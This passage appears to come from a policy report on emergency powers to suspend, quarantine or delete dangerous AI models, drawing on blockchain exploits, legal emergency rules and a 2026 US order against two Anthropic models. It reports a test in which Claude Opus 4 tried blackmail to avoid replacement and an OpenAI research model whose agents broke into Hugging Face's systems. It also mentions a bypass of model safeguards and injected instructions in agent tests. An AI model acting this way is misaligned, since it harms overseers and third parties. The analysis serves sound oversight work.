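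Leshner at first put the largest possible loss at 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million. But a reserve kept feeding tokens into the faulty contract, which raised the amount at risk to about 480,000. Users had claimed about 168,000 by the time of The Block's report. By mid-October they had returned 163,000 and still held about 200,000, so they had claimed roughly 363,000. An immediate stop on the first night might therefore have prevented the later claims of about 195,000 COMP. Tally, a newsletter on blockchain governance, valued a similar number of unreturned tokens at around $60 million.

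In an emergency, a small group chosen by Compound's community could pause new deposits, borrowing, transfers and forced sales of collateral, according to *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023), but it could not pause the rewards.

Within hours of discovering the bug, members drafted Proposal 63 to stop the payout by temporarily disabling rewards. It passed by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but its author cancelled it on October 6 because it would have broken other services that claimed COMP automatically. A repair without that side effect took effect on October 8, nine days after the bug. If someone had built and tested a switch for rewards beforehand, they would probably have found those dependencies in time.

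Beanstalk, which issued a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, had an emergency route for passing proposals that was too fast. Ordinary proposals took effect only after voting had closed. An emergency proposal could take effect as soon as it had two thirds of the votes and a day had passed since its submission.

Gmhacker.eth recounts in *Hack Analysis* how an attacker used this route on April 17, 2022. The day before, the attacker had submitted a proposal to transfer the service's funds to themselves and another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. Once the day had passed, they took out more than $1 billion in flash loans, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction. In that one transaction, they converted the money into voting power, passed the proposal, collected the funds and repaid the loans.

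The commonly reported loss from the Beanstalk theft is $182 million (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*). *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022) says about $77 million of users' assets were stolen, not counting Beanstalk's own tokens. Most of the difference was those tokens, which the team later destroyed. The team paused the service only after the money had gone.

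The one-day wait had failed because the attacker did not need any votes until it was over. Anyone who checked the count during that day would have seen nothing alarming. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) notes that newly acquired tokens carried full voting power with no holding period. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on similar organisations, says that many of them protect themselves against flash loans with a delay between a proposal and the start of voting. Beanstalk's experience suggests that such a delay helps only if votes bought during or after it do not count.

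| | Compound, 2021 | Beanstalk, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in place | Seven days for any change, including a repair | One day after an emergency proposal, none between the vote and the transfer |
| Time to stop the loss | Nine days | The money left in a single transaction |
| Loss | About 190,000 COMP unreturned, worth about $60 million | $182 million as reported, about $77 million of it in users' other assets |
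| What it needed | A switch that a few people could use to pause rewards at once | Votes only from tokens held before the proposal, a second count after a wait, and someone able to cancel |

Waiting a few minutes before the second count would have stopped the flash-loan attack, because the attacker could not have kept the borrowed money that long. It would not have stopped someone who bought the tokens outright, so Beanstalk also needed a longer wait and a person with the power to cancel.

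Both services could have used the same design, in which a few people can pause any function immediately but nobody can quickly move money or rewrite the code. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 attacks and failures and examined 52 emergency responses closely. The median time to contain the damage was about 30 minutes when a few keyholders could act and 60 to 90 minutes when a council had to. Full votes took days or weeks. Narrow measures, such as freezing one account or feature, worked at least as well as pausing a whole service.

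Speed was not everything, though. Councils contained the damage more successfully than keyholders, at 54% against 38%, although only nine of the cases involved councils. To compare designs, Elem and Talmon estimate the expected cost of each as

C + Σ P(h) · (T · D(h) + B)

where C is the standing cost of trusting someone with emergency powers, P(h) is the chance of an incident of type h, D(h) is the damage it does per hour, T is the number of hours needed to contain it, and B is the disruption caused by the pause. Replacing a seven-day process with a 30-minute one makes T 336 times smaller.

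They treat B as a single shock that does not grow with the length of the pause. That may be reasonable for a few hours, but an AI company will keep losing customers to rivals as a halt goes on, so a company that allows quick halts should also review them quickly.

### Where staging fails

A long plan may never reach its last step. If each of six steps has an independent 95% chance of happening when it should, all six will do so about 74% of the time. Stalling after the model is quarantined may do little damage, but stalling at a cap on requests leaves a dangerous model running. The early steps should therefore escalate automatically when their time runs out, unless someone stops them, while the later steps should wait for a decision.

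Mild first steps can also warn an adversary. A thief already inside the company's network might see a new limit on requests and copy the weights that night. Against someone who can react, the company should skip the milder steps and suspend access at the same time as it locks the weights. This has little downside, because the company can unlock the weights within hours.

A temporary stage may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because leaving a model quarantined is easier than reconsidering the decision. Users then lose the model as completely as if engineers had deleted it, and it can still be stolen. An expiry date can force a decision, but it must apply to the quarantine, not to the power to impose one. Balancer, a blockchain exchange, had designed some of its pools of money so that its team could pause them only for a limited period after launch. When an attacker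 exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools but could no longer pause the older ones, as Elem and Talmon describe.

Some acts, such as publishing a model's weights or a security flaw, cannot be done in stages. Once outsiders have the weights or know about the flaw, nobody can make them give up their copies or forget what they learned. O'Brien and colleagues say that the restrictions they propose are largely unenforceable for openly released models. The best substitute is to take a smaller step first that may reveal a reason not to publish, such as letting testers use the model on the developer's own computers or telling only the maker of the faulty software.

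### Building delays and rollback into AI systems

Several proposals from 2026 would apply similar rules to AI agents, whose mistakes can spread before a person notices. *Parallax* (2026) would save a copy of the affected data before an agent deletes or overwrites anything. *CoAgent* (2026) would have programmers write each tool in three parts, which save what a reversal will need, perform the action, and restore the earlier state if necessary. The saving has to come first because deleting a database also deletes the information needed to rebuild it. *CoAgent* holds back any action that can't be reversed, such as a payment or an email to an outsider, until the agents ahead of it in the queue have finished.

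This idea is familiar and well tested for files and databases, but it is much less useful once an action has affected someone outside the system. *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible acts of that kind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, and even fewer offered a way to reverse outside effects.

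Rollback can also weaken other checks. In a simulation by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent could add to a private file without asking permission if the system had first saved a copy. All 15 eligible changes could be reversed exactly, but 14 came from runs in which testers had planted malicious instructions, where a person's attention might have been most valuable. The rules would still have required a person's approval for all 29 attack actions that the researchers could trace. In another 18 runs where the attack succeeded, however, they could not tell which action was responsible, so it remains unclear whether the skipped approvals would have mattered.

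Returning to the previous state is not always safe either. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the system can roll back an action if no decision arrives before a timeout. That suits a half-finished purchase, but rolling back the suspension of a dangerous model would put it online again, so whoever sets up the system has to specify which state is safe. A rule that delayed every major operation would repeat Compound's mistake. The delay should cover destruction and release, while limits, suspensions and locks should take effect at once.

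A rollback window for model weights carries a risk that a window for ordinary files does not, because the saved copy is the source of the danger. If the company has good reason to think its defences will fail, it may have to destroy the last copy before the window ends.

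## Emergency powers: acting at once and reviewing afterwards

Some dangers leave no time for a waiting period or a second vote. In such cases the law usually lets someone act immediately but attaches a sunset clause, which ends the measure unless a person or body with better information renews it. Because the review comes after the act, this approach suits suspending a model, which can be reversed, but not deleting it.

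### A court order without notice

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before the other side knows about the case. The applicant must swear to specific facts showing that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could respond. The applicant's lawyer must also explain in writing what they did to notify the other side, or why notice should not be required.

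The judge has to state in the order what the harm is, why it is irreparable and why the other side got no notice. The order lasts at most 14 days, though the judge can extend it by up to another 14 if there is good cause. The court must hold a hearing as early as it can, where the applicant has to argue for a longer injunction or lose the order. The other side can also ask the judge to dissolve the order after giving the applicant two days' notice.

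A private applicant normally has to put up security to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong, which discourages weak applications. The federal government is exempt from this requirement.

The judge decides twice but hears the opposing case only the second time, so the two decisions are less likely to share a mistake than two board votes based on the same briefing.

### Emergencies that lapse unless parliament renews them

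South Africa's apartheid government kept a national state of emergency in force from 1986 to 1990 by renewing it every year. Section 37 of the 1996 constitution makes this much harder. A state of emergency now lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly, after a public debate, extends it for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and every later one needs 60%. Courts can rule on whether the declaration and each extension are valid.

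These rules apply only when a government invokes them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, South African ministers declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law instead. That law let a minister extend the measures month by month without a vote in the Assembly, and they lasted from March 2020 to April 2022.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a steeper version for terrorist attacks. The president could act alone for a week or two, until Congress had time to vote. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months, 60% for another two, 70% for two more, and 80% for every two months after that. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to control the oversight committees, so that Congress would not have to rely on the president's account of the danger.

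The rising threshold is meant to constrain a leader with a loyal majority. Suppose a company's chief executive suspends a model, and a board of nine must vote to keep it suspended. As in the earlier examples, an independent director votes for 90% of warranted suspensions and 20% of unwarranted ones. The table compares a board of nine independent directors with one where five always support the chief executive.

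| Votes needed | Independent board: warranted suspensions renewed | Independent board: unwarranted suspensions renewed | Five loyalists: warranted suspensions renewed | Five loyalists: unwarranted suspensions renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (majority) | 99.9% | 2.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 (60%) | 99.2% | 0.3% | Over 99.9% | 59% |
| 7 (70%) | 94.7% | 0.03% | 99.6% | 18% |
| 8 (80%) | 77.5% | 0.002% | 94.8% | 2.7% |

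On a board with five loyalists, raising the threshold from five votes to eight stops almost all unwarranted renewals and few warranted ones. On an independent board, a simple majority already stops 98% of unwarranted renewals, so higher thresholds mostly end suspensions that should have continued.

Directors' loyalty to the company can also block a halt that is needed. If two of nine directors oppose every halt because it costs the company money, no suspension can get eight votes, however dangerous the model is. Rising majorities therefore suit measures that the people in power want to prolong, such as a government's order against a company it dislikes. They suit a company's own halts much less well, because the company is usually under pressure to resume.

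### Emergencies that last for decades

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 also sets an expiry date, but a weak one. A president's declaration lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, so the person using the emergency powers can renew them alone. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

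Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto the decision. Congress then amended the Act, and ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two thirds of each house. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023 with President Biden's signature.

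A minority of legislators can therefore prolong an emergency in the United States, where 34 of 100 senators are enough to keep it going if the president wants it. In South Africa, a minority can end one after its first extension if 161 of the National Assembly's 400 members withhold their votes.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution sets no time limit on martial law, but the president must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand this. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. The military command banned political activity, including the Assembly's, and sent troops to its building. Some members climbed the fence to get in, while their staff blocked doors with furniture. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law. Yoon announced at about 4:30 a.m. that he would lift it.

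The review was quick partly because members could see without an investigation that the country was not at war. A panel reviewing an order against an AI model would need to test the model and see the evidence against it, and officials could withhold that evidence.

It also came close to failing. The Assembly had 300 members, so the motion needed 151 votes, and soldiers could have defeated it by keeping out 40 of the 190 who voted. Because martial law continued unless the Assembly acted, the president gained by preventing a vote. Under South Africa's rule, preventing a vote would have ended the emergency, though only after three weeks. An AI company or government could combine the two approaches by letting reviewers cancel a suspension at any time and having it lapse if they never get to vote.

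### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In May 2026, the White House cancelled the signing of an executive order on reviewing new AI models, about three hours before the ceremony. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned that the government would have no orderly way to respond when a dangerous model appeared, and would improvise under pressure and overreach. On June 2, the president issued an order that set up a voluntary process in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

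Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

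Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, effective immediately, to cut off access to two models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed online.

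Talks began almost at once. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts published a letter on Sunday asking the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

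### Two accounts of the danger

According to Dawn, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The fear was plausible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A reliable way past Fable 5's safeguards could let hostile governments use some of that ability through an ordinary account.

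David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

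Anthropic describes a much smaller problem. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

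These results are good evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have unlocked. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product and was losing business every day. It also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

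The dispute also had a political side. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. In this setting, a security measure can look like punishment even if officials acted in good faith. Axios reports that OpenAI's model also went through government reviews, which the company called unsustainable, and this is some evidence that the order was not retaliation.

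The order did lead to a stronger safeguard. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem voluntarily, the order achieved what a request had not. But the company could have built the same classifier while the model stayed online with tighter limits.

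### A private letter as the legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls such letters familiar but the breadth of this one unprecedented. A letter suits the government because it takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires.

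Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. This second provision covers a defined set of countries, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

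The main legal doubt is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule under which potential access to a technology is not enough to count as an export.

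Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control. The bill would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered remote access.

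The government also has arguments for the order. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyberweapons. Officials could also argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Neither argument clearly justifies a ban on all questions from foreign users, but both give the order some support.

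In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve "is informed" letters. When a member asked about Jassy's reported warning, Kessler replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment and that this work belonged to CAISI.

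Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had already sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests supported the order and whether other public models had the same abilities. They also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, what would have to happen for the order to end, and who would decide. A judge issuing a restraining order would have had to deal with several of these questions on the first day.

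Companies have limited options for contesting an order like this in court, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with developers in Canada, sued anyway on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond what the law allows (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

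### Testing the order

| | US restraining order without notice | South African state of emergency | Order of June 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None, if the applicant justifies this in writing | None needed | Disputed |
| Reasons | Specific harm, stated in the order | A threat to the life of the nation, then public debate before any extension | A general risk of military-intelligence use, stated in a private letter |
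| Hearing | As early as the court can hold one | Courts can rule on its validity | None scheduled, only talks with the department that issued it |
| Time limit | 14 days, which a judge can extend | 21 days, which the Assembly can extend | None |
| If nobody acts | It lapses | It lapses | It continues |

The missing time limit, though the most obvious defect, may have mattered least. Neither a 14-day nor a 21-day limit would necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner, since the government lifted the controls on June 30. A 14-day order issued on June 12 would have expired on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, but a judge could have extended it to July 10. A 21-day order would have lasted until July 3.

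A deadline might still have changed the negotiations. With no expiry date, Anthropic had to persuade the department to end the order, and the department could wait. If the order had been about to lapse, officials would have had to justify extending it.

The lack of specific reasons and of an early hearing probably did more harm. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the bypass. A company that does not know exactly what the government objects to cannot easily fix the problem or prove that the objection is mistaken. An independent hearing in the first few days would have put the Amazon report and Anthropic's comparison with other models before someone who had not already taken a side. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so a hearing might not have ended the order, but it would have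 produced a reasoned decision.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had any warning. Sacks says the administration asked the company for a fix and it refused. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration contacted it on the Friday of the order, which would have given it hours of warning at most.

Narrower orders were possible, although each had drawbacks. Restricting only countries of concern would have matched the legal provision better, but a foreign intelligence service can easily hide its location. Exempting Anthropic's foreign employees would have had little downside. Rozenshtein points out that the ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and Lutnick exempted those employees from the Mythos 5 controls two weeks later. He could also have exempted the partners using Mythos 5, because the Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards and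 the partners were few enough to check individually.

The most promising alternative was to restrict cybersecurity requests instead of the whole model. Anthropic already had a system for detecting these requests. It could have sent them all to Opus 4.8 while it trained a better classifier, and left Fable 5 available for everything else. Many programmers would have received worse answers for two weeks, and some attackers would still have got through, because the bypass worked by making suspicious requests look harmless. Whether that risk was acceptable depended on how much a successful attacker could gain, which the two sides disagreed about.

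### What 48 hours would have cost and gained

On June 12, officials had a report from a credible company that the safeguards had failed. They did not know how extensive the failure was, and nobody had told Anthropic of any actual harm. The models had been available for three days, so a 48-hour delay would have extended the exposure to five days.

An independent tester could have used those two days to check Anthropic's claim, made that evening, that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do what the Amazon report described. The tester would have needed only the report, a few rival models and time to run the same prompts on them. CAISI could probably have done this over the weekend, though a broader search for worse uses of the bypass would have taken longer. Anthropic had also required Fable 5 data to be kept for 30 days, so it could have searched past conversations for signs that anyone else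 had used the technique.

A delay would have given attackers two more days to use the bypass. If officials had announced the delay, they would also have revealed that a bypass existed. If a foreign service had discovered software flaws in that time, it would still have known about them after the model went offline.

For a rough comparison of waiting with suspending at once, let c be the daily loss from an unnecessary suspension and h the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model online. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. Suppose that two days of testing have a 50% chance of exposing a false alarm and never clear a dangerous model, and that any suspension they fail to end lasts the full 18 days.

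| Policy | Average loss if the alarm is false | Average loss if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend at once with no fixed review | 18c | 0 |
| Wait 48 hours, then suspend unless tests clear the model | 9c | 2h |
| Suspend at once, then restore after 48 hours if tests clear the model | 10c | 0 |

If there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, waiting is better than what the government did if h is less than 4.5 times c. For a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, c is large, so a delay might well have been the better of those two choices. But on June 12 nobody could rule out a much larger h, since a single attack on a power grid or a bank could do more harm than weeks of lost access.

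Suspending at once and reviewing after 48 hours is safer than waiting, and the loss is only slightly greater if the alarm is false. At even odds, it is better than waiting unless h is less than half of c. If the chance of real danger is only 10%, it is better whenever h is more than 4.5 times c. Compared with the actual order, it reduces the loss by an average of 8c in a false alarm but does not reduce it in a real one. June 12 therefore mainly lacked a prompt review, and a delay would have been a poor substitute.

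These figures assume that a two-day suspension does only two days' worth of damage. It could do more, because some customers may leave for good, and defenders of hospitals and power companies may lose a tool in the middle of an attack. If the first hours of a suspension are the most harmful, blocking only cybersecurity requests for 48 hours becomes more attractive. The assumption that tests never clear a dangerous model matters less to the choice between waiting and suspending first, because both policies rely on the same tests.

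### What officials can do now

The Commerce Department still has the power it used. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for new models. The process is hardly voluntary if companies that stay out of it risk losing a product overnight, but the threat may also persuade them to share their models before release, when delays do less damage.

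Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but it objects to how officials did so in June. It has called for a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lawmakers have since proposed two versions, but neither had become law by late September.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the more detailed bill on July 23. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to restrict individual users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. Regulators would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or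 moving customers to an earlier version.

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions if they were proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights so that the order could be reversed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in force. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and the company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

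Under that timetable, Anthropic would have had to file its request by June 14 and could have expected an answer by June 19, well before the June order ended. But if the Secretary did not answer, the request would fail and the order would continue. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so an inattentive official could leave one in force indefinitely unless a court intervened. The official who issued the order would also review it. Requiring someone else to renew the order after a week or two would fix both problems.

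The bill might not have applied in June. The Secretary could issue an order only after finding that an incident had occurred, such as an AI system concealing its actions from monitors or escaping its developer's control. Unintended behaviour would also count if it caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Behaviour in structured safety tests would not count. A bypass that researchers found in testing, with no known victims, would probably fall outside these definitions. This would protect companies from orders based on a frightening demonstration, but officials could not use the power to prevent a first incident.

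Senators have discussed a power that would apply earlier. The government could block the release of some models, and a company could challenge the decision in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a release is easier to reverse than withdrawing a model from people who already depend on it. The draft would also override state AI laws. Rozen (2026) reported in September, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that senators were considering a legal duty for companies to design safe products, with a role for the federal courts. By September 29, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

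State laws offer fewer emergency powers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as centred on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. These duties can give officials early evidence of a danger, but no way to switch a model off. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

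A state can also ask a judge to act under its existing laws. On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a court to order a halt to OpenAI's model development (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Going through a court is slower than sending a letter, but the attorney general has to present evidence and OpenAI can answer it.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials an explicit power. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. The office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, and if the company offers adequate safety commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission says it prefers to begin with informal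 compliance talks and use its formal powers if those fail. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 94 of the same law gives companies the procedural rights that EU product-safety rules already provide. Officials must state their exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to reply. In an urgent case they can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the decision promptly. This resembles the American restraining order, except that the officials review their own decision and the measure has no fixed expiry date.

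A prompt review also requires people who can test a frontier model in days. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Until the office has more staff, an emergency restriction in Europe could last longer than the evidence justifies because nobody is free to re-examine it.

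## Deleting a model

Deletion is the last step of a staged response to a dangerous model. If engineers have already locked the weights in storage, deleting them removes only the remaining danger of keeping them there, and only if nobody has another copy.

### Finding every copy

A company usually runs a leading model on many servers, often in several data centres, and cloud companies that resell access may run it on their own machines. Training also leaves behind checkpoints, versions of the weights saved along the way. Engineers make further versions by compressing the model to make it cheaper to run, or by training it a little more for a special task. A search for files identical to the original will miss the checkpoints and modified versions, although some may be just as dangerous.

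SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports advice from the security company Sysdig that developers should back up weights as rigorously as production databases. Backups protect a model against accidents and sabotage, but deleting the model then requires finding and deleting every backup too.

An ordinary delete command often removes only the record of where a file is, and the data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Engineers can overwrite or shred the disk, or they can destroy the encryption keys, which also makes forgotten encrypted backups unreadable. But destroying the keys doesn't affect already decrypted copies, and servers normally decrypt the weights to run the model.

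A careful search can easily fail. If a company has 50 copies of a model and its staff have an independent 98% chance of finding and deleting each one, they have only about a 36% chance of deleting them all.

It is also hard to prove that a deletion is complete, because a company has no direct way to show that no copies remain. Auditors can compare an inventory of copies with the access logs and confirm that the keys are gone. This will catch carelessness, but it may miss a copy that an employee took home before the logging began.

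If thieves have the weights, or the company has published them, deleting the company's own copy may make matters worse, because the company needs that copy to find out what outsiders can do with theirs and to test defences.

### What deletion adds to quarantine

| | Quarantine | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Possible while any copy exists | Impossible, if no copy survives |
| Later use | A new board, owner or government can bring the model back | Someone would have to train a similar model |
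| Investigation | Investigators can run the model again under guard | They have only logs and earlier test results |
| Research | Can continue, if the company allows access | Ends |
| Fallback | The company can return to the model if its successor fails | None |
| Users | Lose access, perhaps temporarily | Lose access for good |
| Possible moral harm to the model | People can reconsider as they learn more | Nobody can put it right |

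Deleting a model can set investigators back more than people expect, because logs only record what the model did in one set of circumstances. With the weights, investigators can change the instructions, run the same situation a hundred times and find out what caused the behaviour.

Storing a model's weights costs very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it can cost to develop a leading model. *Model weight preservation*, a Meditations on Digital Minds essay on whether keeping weights benefits AI systems, reports three AI models' estimates of the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three were below $100 a year. These are rough guesses that leave out guards and a secure vault, but even an expensive vault would cost little compared with development.

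The main drawback of quarantine is therefore the risk of theft, and much of that risk may come from copies outside the vault. Suppose the vaulted copy has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance a forgotten copy exists somewhere, and a 5% chance it would leak if it does. The possible forgotten copy then adds one percentage point to the risk. Deleting the vaulted copy would remove about a tenth of the total, while a better search for forgotten copies could remove most of the rest and let the company keep its model.

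A stolen model also gives the thief less of an advantage over time. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes freely downloadable models as three to six months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, most of the extra danger from a stolen model falls in the first months of its quarantine, since criminals could later download something comparable. A few months could still be long enough for a catastrophe, and the argument fails for a model with an unusual ability that public models do not acquire.

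Quarantine protects less well than deletion against the company itself, because whoever controls the keys later could run the model. That might be a board short of money, a buyer in a bankruptcy sale or a government that wants the model's most dangerous abilities. A company can reduce this risk by splitting the key among outsiders, several of whom would have to agree before anyone could run the model. Deletion doesn't rely on anyone's future good behaviour, which may be its clearest advantage.

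### The research model OpenAI locked away

OpenAI had to choose between the two in July 2026, after AI agents in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased research model had driven most of the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, by July 23 the company had shut down all work on that model family and locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives.

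In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers. The next day, it found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. A large company with outside security experts available therefore needed more than a week to account for the versions of one model family on its own systems.

OpenAI then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began re-encrypting them so that the old keys no longer open them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, describes the weights as quarantined. It doesn't mention a plan to delete them or a date for deciding whether to do so.

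A quarantined model is useful as evidence only to people who can access it. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the agents' behaviour, apparently without access to the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had good reasons to restrict a model that had just broken out of its test environment. But if no independent investigator can ever run the model, much of the benefit of quarantining it is lost, while the risk of theft remains.

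### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

Anthropic's November 2025 commitment covers publicly released models and models in significant internal use. Anthropic gave four reasons for worrying about retirement: the losses to users, the losses to researchers, the possible harm to the model, and the concern that a model may misbehave to avoid being replaced.

This worry comes from tests. In one, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The testers left it little choice but to accept replacement or use blackmail. It tried blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails described a replacement that shared its values. When it had milder options, it tended to plead with the people in charge instead. Because the scenario was contrived, the result doesn't show how often a model would behave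 this way in ordinary use.

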